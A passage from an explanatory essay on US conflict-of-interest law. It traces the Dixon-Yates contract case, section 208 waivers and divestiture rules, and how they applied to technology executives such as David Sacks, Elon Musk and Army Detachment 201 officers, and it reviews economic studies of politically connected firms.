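By then several people had seen the problem. First Boston had recently arranged the financing for a similar plant, so it was the obvious choice for this one. One of Wenzell's colleagues at the bureau thought he was "working both sides of the street". Dixon's lawyer raised the matter in about the third week of February. On February 23, Wenzell told Hughes that people might accuse him of using his government position to win business for the bank, but Hughes thought he was exaggerating. Three days later, First Boston's lawyers told Wenzell to resign from the bureau "forthwith and in writing". They reminded him twice in March.

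Wenzell stopped working for the bureau in early April without resigning. On April 12, the day Dixon and Yates submitted a second proposal, he met them as a vice president of First Boston. The bank became the project's main financial agent and was to receive 60 percent of the fee. It later decided to charge nothing, for the first time in its history, but did not announce this until February 1955, the day after a senator criticized Wenzell's role in a speech.

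The Atomic Energy Commission signed the contract in November 1954. The following summer, President Eisenhower decided to cancel it because Memphis was going to build its own power plant. After months of negotiations over compensation, the commission announced that it could not recognize the contract. The company Dixon and Yates had formed sued for its expenses, and the Court of Claims awarded it $1,867,545.56.

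### Why the Supreme Court refused to enforce the contract

The government relied on section 434 of title 18, a criminal statute that Congress had first passed in 1863 after a House committee exposed corrupt purchasing for the Union armies. It prohibited anyone "directly or indirectly interested" in a company's profits or contracts from acting for the United States in business with that company. Wenzell did not work for the utilities, but he could expect to profit if they got their contract and hired First Boston.

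The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Wenzell had broken this law and that the company could not recover its money. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the statute set an objective standard. The government had to prove only that Wenzell's position exposed him to temptation, whether or not he gave in to it. It did not have to prove that he was corrupt, that he knew he was breaking the law, or that the contract was a bad one.

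Warren read the law this way for two main reasons. First, someone with a financial interest may favor it without meaning to. He thought Wenzell had been, at the least, "subconsciously tempted" to please the people who could give his bank business, much as Truman's committee had argued about the dollar-a-year men nineteen years earlier. Second, corruption is hard to detect. If Wenzell had failed to press the utilities on a cost estimate, nobody could easily have shown whether he was favoring them or making an ordinary mistake. A rule requiring proof of harm would therefore miss many of the cases it was meant to prevent.

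The company argued that Wenzell was only an occasional consultant, without a salary or an oath of office, and that he had left before the final negotiations. Warren replied that an unpaid representative is just as likely to put his own interests first. Wenzell had helped shape the proposal that became the framework of the contract. The law would be easy to evade if an official could influence a deal and leave before anyone signed it.

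Wenzell's superiors had known about his position at First Boston, but Warren held that they had no power to excuse him. Superiors might not understand a conflict, or might share it. Dodge and Hughes wanted a private power plant built as much as Wenzell did, so they were poorly placed to notice whether he was conceding too much to get it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had been reluctant to buy the power, did not learn until December 1954 that he had been supplying information to the utilities.

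Refusing to pay the company was harsh, because the government had chosen Wenzell and the company had not. Warren answered that punishing only the adviser would still leave the public paying for the contract. He also noted that Dixon and Yates had recognized the conflict early. They could have refused to negotiate with Wenzell, or told everyone that they would not hire First Boston if he took part. The decision gave later contractors a strong reason to take such steps, since they risked losing their contracts if they ignored an official's conflict.

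Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that Wenzell had acted for the government but denied that he had an interest in the contract. While Wenzell was at the bureau, First Boston had no agreement with the utilities, even an informal one, and they remained free to hire another bank. Harlan thought a mere probability of getting business was too vague a basis for a criminal offense. He also described the government's defense as "far from ingratiating".

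Harlan's point about fair warning is reasonable, since many advisers work for firms that might someday profit from a project. But his test would have been easy to evade. Experienced bankers don't need an agreement to know who will probably get the work, and they could have put off making one until the adviser had left the government.

The company also warned that the government would lose its part-time consultants if merely doing their jobs broke the law. Warren answered only that his decision covered officials who might benefit financially from the business they conducted. He agreed with a lower-court judge that only Congress could make exceptions.

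### The 1962 statute

Congress provided some exceptions less than two years later. President Kennedy had asked Congress in 1961 to rewrite the conflict-of-interest laws, and the new statute became law on October 23, 1962. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, the statute repealed section 434 and replaced it with section 208, which is still in force.

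The new law was broader in most respects. Section 434 had covered business between the government and a company, while section 208 covers almost any specific decision in which an official has a financial interest. The maximum fine rose from $2,000 to $10,000 and the maximum prison term stayed at two years, until Congress replaced these penalties in 1989. But the new law let a superior excuse an official in advance, which Warren had said Wenzell's superiors could not do.

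Congress also created the category of special government employee, a temporary official who expects to serve no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. Someone like Wenzell, who spent a day or two a week in Washington, would fit this description. Section 208 applies to these employees, but they are exempt from the ban on outside pay.

The change in wording from section 434 to section 208 could matter if the government took over an industry again. Section 434 applied to anyone who "acts as an officer or agent" of the United States, while section 208 applies to an "officer or employee". In 1952 the Secretary of Commerce appointed steel company presidents as operating managers by telegram, and they remained private executives. They were arguably agents of the government, but less clearly its employees. A government that wanted section 208 to cover such managers would be wise to appoint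 them formally.

### What section 208 forbids

The U.S. statute 18 USC 208 makes it a crime for an official to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. Participation includes making or recommending a decision, giving advice and investigating, so the rule also covers advisers who leave the final decision to someone else.

The interests of certain other people and organizations count as the official's own. These include his spouse, minor children and business partners; any organization he serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee; and anyone with whom he is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement for future employment.

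An executive on leave who has a written right to return to her company therefore has to treat the company's interests as her own, even if she owns no shares in it, while one who only hopes to return does not. The law has to draw this line somewhere, because prosecutors can't charge someone for hoping to return, but it leaves out one of the most common ties between executives and their industries.

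"Particular matter" is a fairly broad term. It includes a contract or a lawsuit, and can include a rule for a single industry, but not a general policy that affects a large and varied group of people. In 1987 and 1988 Congress temporarily gave staff at the Interior Department and the Indian Health Service a narrower definition, limited to matters "involving specific parties", and it repealed this in 1989. Everyone else must avoid more than just decisions that name their own company. This rule is stricter than the one for Nelson's men, who were supposed to stay out of decisions that "directly" affected their companies, because it can cover an order that treats all steelmakers alike.

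The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) adds that the official must step aside if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. First Boston's interests would now count as Wenzell's because he worked there. His lawyers could still argue that the contract's effect on the bank was too uncertain, a question close to the one that divided Warren and Harlan.

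### When an official can get a waiver

An official with a conflict can request a waiver from the person responsible for appointing him. He must first describe the matter and fully disclose his interest. That person can grant the waiver only by deciding, in writing and in advance, that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. The head of the agency usually makes this decision, but the White House counsel makes it for the President's staff.

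The government's need for a person does not by itself satisfy this standard. Even if someone with a very large interest were the only person in the country who understood a problem, the appointing official would still have to certify that the interest was unlikely to affect that person's work. But *Part 2640* of the Code of Federal Regulations allows the appointing official to consider that need, along with how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the person has, and whether a change of duties would solve the problem.

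In 1989 Congress made it easier to use experts on advisory committees. A special government employee on such a committee can get a waiver if the need for the employee's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". The government can therefore openly accept a serious conflict to get advice it wants. Such a waiver is easier to justify for a committee member than for a manager, because other members can challenge the expert's recommendations and someone else decides whether to follow them.

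The ethics office can also exempt whole classes of interests that it considers too remote or too small to matter, such as holdings in diversified mutual funds. A separate exemption covers certain interests that officials hold by birth as members of Native American tribes.

Anyone can ask the agency for a copy of an individual waiver, though the agency may withhold some information. This publicity is a useful check, because an agency head may hesitate to sign a statement that would look absurd in a newspaper. But the official who grants the waiver is often the one who recruited the executive and wants the work done, and Warren had warned about relying on such superiors.

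### Outside pay and forced sales of shares

Section 208 restricts what officials may decide, and section 209, the successor to the 1917 ban on outside pay, restricts who may pay them. *18 U.S.C. § 209* allows officials to remain in a former employer's pension, insurance, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan. Section 208 can still apply to such a plan, because an official whose bonus depends on the company's profits has a financial interest in them.

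The ban does not apply to special government employees or to anyone who serves without pay. Exceptions also allow employees of private organizations to keep their company pay while assigned to federal agencies under a formal exchange program, and allow employers to make up the difference in salary for reservists called to active duty under certain laws.

The law on pay therefore still allows the dollar-a-year arrangement. But because an executive on loan is still her company's employee, section 208 keeps her out of particular matters that affect the company unless she gets a waiver. She could help plan the supply of a metal that her company neither makes nor uses, but not run the branch for her own industry, as many of Nelson's men did.

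The exemption from the pay ban would survive even if the Defense Production Act lapsed, because it is part of the criminal code and has no expiry date. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reported that most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, and described a bill to extend them to 2031. The Act's funding was still in use on October 8, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries.

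An official whose conflict is too large for a waiver can sell the shares. This could produce a large tax bill, so section 1043 of the tax code lets officials postpone the tax on a sale that the conflict rules require. The official must get a certificate of divestiture before selling and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Suppose she paid $1 million for shares that are now worth $50 million. At a capital gains rate of 20 percent, she could postpone:

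20% × ($50 million − $1 million) = $9.8 million

She would owe tax on that gain when she sold the new investments. Special government employees cannot use this relief, so a temporary adviser who has to sell must pay the tax at once.

### An executive who owns shares in the company she runs

Suppose the government takes temporary control of a company that makes electrical transformers. It asks the chief executive to keep running it as a full-time federal official on a government salary. She resigns her company post but keeps her 1 percent stake, worth $50 million. The owners will keep the profits and bear the losses, as the railroads' owners expected to in 1950.

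In her first month she might face these decisions:

| Decision | Effect on the company | Effect on her 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the workers' pay | Loses $20 million a year | Loses $200,000 a year |
| Switch to a cheaper copper supplier | Gains $3 million a year | Gains $30,000 a year |
| Give a competitor a valuable design | Loses $50 million | Loses $500,000 |
| Ask the government for more compensation | Gains $100 million | Gains $1 million |

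Each of these is a particular matter with a direct and predictable effect on her shares, so she would have to stay out of all four, and out of almost every other important contract, investment or dispute that came to her. Wenzell could have avoided his conflict by staying out of one contract, or First Boston could have given up the financing, but a chief executive has no such choice because the company's business is her whole job.

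Someone else would have to make the decisions. Her deputy could, but he probably owns shares too, and even if he doesn't, he would be deciding questions worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to his boss. A government official with no ties to the company could decide them, but then that official would really be running it, and the government would be paying the chief executive for work she was not allowed to do.

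A guaranteed income like the one the railroads received in 1918 would remove some of these conflicts. The choice of copper supplier would no longer affect the owners' income while federal control lasted. But she would still have an interest in the amount of the guarantee, in how well the government maintained the factory, and in whether a competitor got the design.

A waiver would be hard to justify. The appointing official would have to certify that a $50 million interest in the company was unlikely to affect her work running it. The government's need for her would support a waiver, but her wide discretion would weigh against it, and changing her duties enough to remove the conflict would mean taking the job away. The easier test for advisory committees would not apply.

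An executive could serve without government pay (as a "WOC") under the Defense Production Act. Her old company could then pay her, but it would become her employer again, so she would have a conflict even if she sold all her shares. She could advise on policy matters but not decide them.

Her remaining option is to sell the shares. As a full-time official she could postpone the tax, and after the sale she could legally make all four decisions. So for someone in her position, the modern rules have much the same effect as McAdoo's severance rule, but they go further because his rule did not mention shares.

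After the sale, she could still hope to return to the company when federal control ended. But if its owners offered her the old job while she was still running the company for the government, she would have to decline before any negotiations began. Otherwise the company's interests would count as hers again, and she would have to step aside from the same decisions as before.

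## Technology executives in federal posts since 2025

None of the technology executives who have taken federal posts since 2025 has run a seized company. The best-documented cases concern part-time advisers who kept their firms or their private-sector jobs. Conflict-of-interest rules should work better for these advisers than for an executive running a company for the government, because an adviser can stay out of a decision and still have plenty of other work.

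### David Sacks and the cryptocurrency waiver

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from early 2025 until March 2026. He took no pay and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports in a letter that the White House had scaled back the post because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or become a full-time official (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks wrote that he would spend half his time in Washington and half "in Silicon Valley staying on the cutting edge".

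That plan just fitted the yearly limit for special government employees:

52 weeks × 5 days ÷ 2 = 130 days

On March 5, 2025, White House counsel David Warrington signed a waiver that let Sacks work on cryptocurrency policy. According to The Lever, a news site that reviewed the memo, Warrington waived "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. These are matters that affect a whole industry or class of people, such as a rule for all cryptocurrency exchanges. The waiver did not cover matters like a contract with one exchange, so Sacks still had to stay out of decisions about particular companies he had invested in.

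Without the waiver, section 208 would have kept him out of many industry-wide decisions as well. For cryptocurrency, Warrington left him subject to roughly the same rule that Donald Nelson applied to the dollar-a-year men in 1942.

Sacks and Craft had already sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related investments, at least $85 million of which was his own. He said he had sold all his own cryptocurrency before the administration began. Fortune (2025) reported in March that he kept stakes through Craft in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for customers, and Lightning Labs, which develops software for bitcoin. These stakes made up about 2.5 percent and 1.1 percent of his assets, respectively.

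Warrington acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. But the private cryptocurrency companies came to less than 3.8 percent of Sacks's investment assets, and Warrington concluded that this was too little to be likely to affect his integrity. A commentary published that December by Fortune (2025) put Sacks's net worth at about $2 billion. If his investment assets were worth roughly that much, the stakes he kept could have been worth up to:

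3.8% × $2 billion = $76 million

A policy that made those companies half as valuable again would then have earned him as much as $38 million.

Because $76 million matters less to a billionaire than to most people, it is reasonable, up to a point, to judge an interest by its share of a person's wealth. But this test lets the richest officials keep the largest stakes. It also assumes that people care about gains only in proportion to their wealth, but many rich investors work very hard for gains of $38 million.

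Outsiders could not check the percentages because Sacks filed a confidential financial disclosure form. In May 2025, Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics to seek his consent to publish it. She also asked whether the White House had consulted the office and what the office had recommended.

Sacks has said that the office approved his waivers, but according to Warren's letter, the memo shows only that the White House consulted the office, as the law requires. The memo adds that "the waiver decision is within the sound discretion of the agency", in this case the White House. The office was also poorly placed to object, because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director about a month earlier, and by May its acting head was Jamieson Greer, also Trump's trade representative.

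### What Sacks kept in AI

On June 13, 2025, the White House posted a second memo, this one on AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his interests in companies that build the leading AI models or run the largest data centers, such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, adds Amazon to the list. But the report found from public documents that Sacks and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

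The number of stakes is hard to interpret without the size of each one. By 2025 many software companies had some tie to AI, and a venture firm may hold a small part of hundreds of them. Four hundred tiny stakes could matter less to Sacks than one large holding in xAI would have.

He worked on policies that affected such companies. He helped shape the executive order of December 11, 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group that opposes industry influence in government, credits him with co-writing the White House AI Action Plan and negotiating a May 2025 deal that allowed the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from American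 companies, including Nvidia. The group points out that he held investments in the company that makes Nvidia's chips, but it does not establish whether he still held them in May.

Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" written so that Sacks could profit from his position. She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". The comparison is slightly unfair, because Congress created waivers and an official who follows a valid one has not broken section 208. But her main objection was that the White House had not analyzed the conflicts rigorously enough, and briefly stating that a stake is small does not address that objection.

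Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". That is good evidence that he did not take the post mainly to get rich. It is weaker evidence that his advice was impartial, since an official who has lost money by serving can still gain from decisions that affect the shares he has kept.

Craft also benefited from Sacks's position in a way that a list of shares would not show. When the startup Vultron announced a $22 million funding round in July 2025, it highlighted that its investor Craft Ventures was "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, treated the announcement as a sign of how closely his two roles had become connected. A startup choosing between two investors might well prefer the one with a partner in the White House,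 even if that partner never does anything for it.

Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, told NPR that he was less worried about Sacks's conflicts of interest, saying, "My bigger problem is his judgment." Bannon thought Sacks cared only about the industry's growth and ignored public safety. If he was right, Sacks could have given much the same advice even after selling every share. The Truman Committee had similarly complained about the opinions executives brought with them from business, which section 208 does not cover.

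### From adviser to committee chairman

In September 2025 Warren wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked, and raised the possibility that he had already exceeded his 130-day limit (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). About 173 weekdays had passed since the inauguration, so he would have had to work on roughly three-quarters of them to reach the limit. Outsiders could not tell whether he had, because the White House had not published his exact count.

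Sacks stepped down in March 2026. Reuters reported that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, and The Daily Signal added that he had not served the 130 days consecutively. The limit was meant for temporary help, but it had allowed him to advise on AI policy for about fourteen months, more than a quarter of a presidential term.

He then became co-chairman of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee that writes reports and recommendations. The White House (2026) had named its first members on March 25 in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. According to the Revolving Door Project, 12 of the 13 members were industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in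 AI.

These appointments are the closest parallel in 2026 to Sacks's original post. The members can only advise, which limits the harm any of them could do alone. But the easier waiver test for advisory committees makes the most sense when members challenge one another. They are less likely to do that when nearly all of them would benefit from the same policies. Huang and Zuckerberg might disagree about the price of chips, for instance, but both have reason to want fewer obstacles to building data centers.

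Sacks remained influential outside the White House staff. In May 2026 Trump abruptly postponed an executive order on AI. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that he did so after Sacks passed on objections from the industry. If Sacks spoke as a private citizen whom the President trusted, section 208 did not apply to him.

By September Trump had a new AI adviser, but Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, saw little reason to expect the public debate about AI safety to change. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that the president and chief operating officer of Sacks’ firm, Craft, were two of the three directors of the Innovation Council, a group campaigning for less regulation of AI.

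### Elon Musk and the government's contracts

Elon Musk had much larger business interests than Sacks, and he kept control of his companies. He led the administration's campaign to cut federal spending and staff, known as the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), while running the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla. His businesses received billions of dollars in government contracts, according to the State Democracy Defenders Fund (2024). In December 2024, before he took the post, the watchdog group asked 16 agencies for their communications with him and his associates.

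Musk was also a special government employee. The White House said that he was unpaid and would file a confidential financial report. In February 2025, a White House official told a court that Musk had no authority to make government decisions himself. Section 208 still applied to his advice.

The main safeguard against Elon Musk's conflicts of interest was recusal. In a February 2025 Oval Office exchange broadcast by Democracy Now!, a reporter reminded him that the White House expected him to identify his own conflicts and excuse himself. Democrats in Congress were urging officials to uphold the ethics laws in his case.

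Recusal suits an adviser with a narrow subject, but Musk's work covered the whole government. He could easily have recused himself from a SpaceX contract, but it would have been harder to judge whether he should recuse himself from a cut to an agency's staff. If an agency had 100 car-safety inspectors and DOGE recommended keeping 60, the recommendation would name no company, and lawyers might call it general management, outside section 208. Yet every car maker, including Tesla, would face fewer inspections. Musk could sincerely have believed that the agency was wasteful, but the public could not have known whether he was acting on that belief or on his financial interest.

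*How Silicon Valley's influence in Washington benefits the tech elite* (Bellan, 2025) reported in May 2025 that more than three dozen employees, allies and investors of Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Palmer Luckey had taken roles in federal agencies. Companies the four men owned, founded or invested in had received contracts worth about $6 billion.

This total, like the Truman Committee's figure for the 66 firms that lent dollar-a-year men, shows how widespread the potential conflicts were but not what they caused. SpaceX was already a leading launch company before 2025, and the government would have bought from it under almost any president. To show favoritism, an investigator would need to find contracts that officials wrote to suit the companies or awarded to them over better or cheaper offers.

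Musk left at the end of May 2025, about 130 calendar days after the inauguration. Sacks was under the same 130-day limit but counted only the days he worked, and he stayed ten months longer.

### The Army's executive reservists

On June 13, 2025, the day the White House posted Sacks's AI memo, the Army commissioned four technologists as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army added three more executives in June 2026, including Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare.

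All seven serve part-time and can keep their civilian careers. The Army also put executives in uniform in 1950, when railroad presidents directed regions of the seized railroads, but the members of Detachment 201 only advise. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) put the pay for a part-time officer of their rank at roughly $10,000 a year, depending on how much they work. Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before, promised to give his pay to a charity for soldiers.

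The officers' pay was small compared with their companies' stakes in military work. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development. OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony, and Meta had just agreed to pursue military work with the weapons maker Anduril. The commissions probably did not lead to OpenAI's contract, since one that large takes a long time to arrange, but the timing made the Army's assurances harder to believe.

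Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported bringing technical talent into the Army, but almost all criticized how it had introduced the unit. Some feared that any later contract with these companies would look like favoritism and sour the Army's relations with their competitors. On July 1 the Democracy Defenders Fund asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the group accused the Army of "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox" and warned that the officers might use nonpublic information to help their employers.

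In June 2025, an Army spokesman responded that the four were "not making acquisition decisions". A year later, another spokesman gave more detail in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), saying that members must stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests. They file confidential financial reports and take ethics training every year, and they cannot take part in choosing vendors. Lawyers review each task before members work on it.

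This account and Military.com's headline about executives who would not recuse themselves can both be true, although they seem to conflict. An officer can stay out of an Army decision about his company and still, as an executive, help the company sell to the Army. He might prepare Palantir's bid one day and discuss supply problems with a general the next. Even if he took no part in the award, he would still know what the general had told him. Adolphe Wenzell, the banker who advised the Budget Bureau in 1954, carried information between the government and his firm in much the same way.

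The Army has dealt with part of this problem by limiting what its advisers work on. Alex Miller, its chief technology officer, gave Sankar as an example in January 2026. "He cannot deal with any program AI, anything in his reserve capacity," Miller told DefenseScoop, adding that Sankar had been very helpful on managing talent. This restriction is serious and probably sensible, but it also means the Army cannot use a leading AI executive's expertise on its AI programs.

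Other members have worked closer to their own fields. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first group influenced the Army's analysis of munitions supplies, investments in its own arms factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and drone defense. Miller mentioned adapting self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea. A strategy can help a company without naming it. For example, if the Army decides that its drones should share a single software system, firms that sell such systems will have a larger market.

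Well before he joined, and days before the 2024 election, Sankar published a 4,000-word call for a "reformation" of Pentagon contracting, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. He later made many of the same points to a Senate committee. He was entitled to argue this as a citizen, and he may be right. But an officer who regularly meets senior generals can also make the case to them in conversation, and a lawyer who reviews written tasks may never hear about it.

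### Who judged the conflicts, and who could check

In each case, the people who accepted the conflict worked for the institution that wanted the executive's help. Warrington, who signed Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver, was the lawyer for the White House, which had shaped the post around Sacks. The Army's own lawyers review what Detachment 201 may do. Musk was supposed to identify his own conflicts, at least initially. In Wenzell's case, the Supreme Court had warned against relying on people in such positions to judge conflicts.

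Outsiders could examine Sacks's arrangement most closely because a signed memo identified some of his holdings, gave their approximate share of his assets and set out the legal reasoning. They could not confirm the figures, but they could argue that 3.8 percent of his fortune was too much, or that the waiver should not have covered a whole industry.

Musk's critics had less information, because a recusal produces no public record unless someone announces it. They could not tell how many decisions he had stayed out of, if any. They could see that DOGE had cut an agency that regulated one of his companies, but not who had proposed the cut or whether Musk had discussed it.

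The Army has published its rules but not how it applies them to each officer, apart from Miller's remark about Sankar. The confidential forms protect the officers' privacy, which may help with recruitment. But the Army could keep the value of their shares secret and still publish the companies and subjects each officer must avoid and the tasks its lawyers have approved. A Palantir competitor could then see whether Sankar had advised on a program it hoped to bid for, and complain before the Army signed the contract.

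## What the record shows about company ties and official decisions

Critics and defenders of company ties disagree about facts as well as principles. The Truman Committee thought ties changed what officials decided. William McAdoo thought railroad executives who resigned from their companies would give the government undivided loyalty. Donald Nelson thought he could not get the experts he needed in 1942 unless their companies kept paying them. Historians and economists have produced evidence relevant to all three beliefs, but little of it tests any of them directly.

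### Large companies and large contracts

Large companies received most of the early war contracts. Between June and December 1940 the Army and Navy awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts, according to the War Production Board's official history, which Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020) quotes. Twenty firms got 60 percent of the money, and 100 firms got 86.4 percent. On average, that comes to:

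Each of the top 20: 60% × $11 billion ÷ 20 = $330 million

Each of the next 80: 26.4% × $11 billion ÷ 80 = about $36 million

Company ties may have contributed to this, but the official history gives a different reason. The officers who placed contracts were personally responsible for their fulfillment, and many investigations had sharply reminded them of it. They thought work was less likely to be finished on time if they spread it among many small contractors. An officer who expects to be held responsible for a late delivery will probably choose a big, established company, whoever is advising the government in Washington.

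The largest and most capable firms were also the most likely to lend executives, so a firm's share of the orders does not show how much it gained by lending them. Suppose a steel company with 8 percent of the country's capacity lends a vice-president and then gets 10 percent of the orders. The extra 2 points might be favoritism, or the company might have newer mills or roll the kind of plate the Navy needs, which might also be why the government wanted its vice-president.

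The Truman Committee's figure of almost $3 billion for 66 firms with dollar-a-year men looks less striking beside the official history. It covers eleven months from June 1940, while the 20 largest contractors received about $6.6 billion in the first seven of those months. If the two sources counted contracts in the same way, then even if the top 20 had received all of the $3 billion, they received at least this much without having a man on the committee's list:

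$6.6 billion − $3 billion = $3.6 billion

A company therefore did not need a dollar-a-year man to get a very large contract, although having one may still have helped.

### What studies of wartime spending have compared

In *The arsenal of democracy*, Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf studied how American military supply contracts, worth about $3 trillion in today's money, were distributed across the states during World War II. They tested whether the Roosevelt administration sent contracts to states that might decide the 1944 presidential election, and found that it mostly did not. A state's industrial capacity in 1939 and its capacity to build aircraft strongly predicted how much it received. Its chance of deciding the election only weakly predicted spending on contracts and new facilities, and under the most plausible assumptions had essentially no relationship with contracts.

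This is good evidence against one kind of favoritism, but not much evidence about company ties. If an official from one Detroit car maker had steered an order to his company from a rival across town, Michigan's total would have stayed the same. The finding about capacity is also compatible with the Truman Committee's complaint that officials from large companies trusted only large companies to do the work. Such officials would also have sent contracts where the big factories already were.

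Plant finance raises a similar problem. The federal government paid for nearly three-quarters of the more than $26 billion that the country invested in new plant and equipment during the war. The Truman Committee suspected that companies liked this because they could keep their civilian factories running. But the government sometimes had its own reason to build new plants instead of converting old ones. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) examines publicly financed plants that the government dispersed outside major cities for security, which it could not have done by converting factories in those cities. Security explains where the plants went, but not which companies ran them or on what terms. An executive on loan to the government would have cared most about those last two decisions.

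*Wartime Controls, Political Connections, and the Pricing of Zaibatsu Rents in Japan* (2026) comes closer to comparing connected firms with unconnected ones. It examines how share prices reacted to political events from 1930 to 1943, and separates firms belonging to the zaibatsu, the large business groups that dominated Japan's economy, from independent military producers. The independents' shares lost value overall around the outbreak of war in Europe in September 1939, and again when Japan allied itself with Germany and Italy a year later, although arms makers might be expected to gain from the approach of war. Their shares also fell when the government tightened its restrictions on dividends and corporate finance in 1939.

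The independents sometimes gained, but their gains often didn't last. Investors apparently expected the big zaibatsu firms in mining, shipping, machinery and metals to profit from government priorities, and doubted that the independents could. The Truman Committee feared a similar outcome in the United States. But the zaibatsu were large and rich as well as politically connected, so they might have coped better with wartime controls even if officials had treated all firms alike. Share prices also reflect what investors expected officials to do, which may differ from what officials did.

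Comparing individual firms could also miss the bias that worried the committee most. If every borrowed executive distrusted small suppliers, a large company that had lent nobody would benefit as much as one that had lent three vice-presidents. A researcher comparing the two would find no difference and might conclude that the executives had been impartial. A better test would compare decisions by men from industry with decisions by career officials who faced similar problems, such as whether to split up an order. Even that test would be imperfect, because the government put men from industry where it thought the problems were hardest.

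### More recent evidence on connected firms

Economists have better data on recent decades. Luechinger and Moser (2020) collected the corporate affiliations of every Senate-confirmed appointee to the Defense Department under six administrations. They tested whether shares in the connected companies rose unusually when the government announced an appointment. If a company's shares normally move with the market but rise 3 percent on a day when the market rises 2 percent, the "abnormal return" is 1 percent.

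Abnormal returns were positive, and they were larger for top posts and for announcements that investors had not anticipated. The same test showed no effect for close competitors or on other dates. The result for competitors makes an industry-wide explanation less likely. If investors had expected the new appointee to buy more aircraft, the shares of rival aircraft makers should have risen too.

The finding also bears on whether resigning from a company removes the conflict of interest. People who take such posts leave their companies first, and some, like the Boeing executive who became an assistant secretary of the Navy in the early 1980s, sever every financial tie. Investors still seem to have expected the companies to benefit. They may have been wrong, or may have expected the benefit to come from the official's understanding of the company's products rather than from favoritism. Luechinger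 and Moser also acknowledge that earlier American evidence conflicts. One study found that connections made no difference, while another found large share-price gains for firms connected to Timothy Geithner when he was nominated as Treasury secretary.

Ağca and Igan, in *The Lion's Share*, studied contracts instead of share prices. They found that during an unexpected surge in American defense spending, firms that lobbied received around a third more in defense contracts than firms that did not. The results were similar for firms that had made campaign contributions or had politically connected board members. But they warn that their data cannot show that the connections caused the difference. A firm with a lot to sell to the Pentagon has more reason to lobby it, and would probably win more contracts even without lobbying.

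A gap of that size would be important even if it fell well short of explaining most contracts. Suppose that lending executives had raised the 66 wartime firms' contracts by a third:

Without the ties: $3 billion ÷ 1⅓ = $2.25 billion

Due to the ties: $3 billion − $2.25 billion = $750 million

Lobbying differs from lending an executive, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how ties could have cost the public a lot of money while three-quarters of the contracts would have gone to the same firms without those ties.

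The largest of these studies concerns people who move from government to business. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one of these people who had worked for one of 187 federal agencies. Firms were more likely to receive government contracts after they appointed a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years.

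A former official may simply know how the agency buys things and help the firm write a better bid. But Emery and Faccio's summary for the website ProMarket is headlined *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), and better bids alone should not have cost the public money. Contracts that a firm won after appointing a former official do not show whether that official had favored the firm while still in government. That was the danger with executives who expected to return to their industry after the war.

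### The railroad men after 1920

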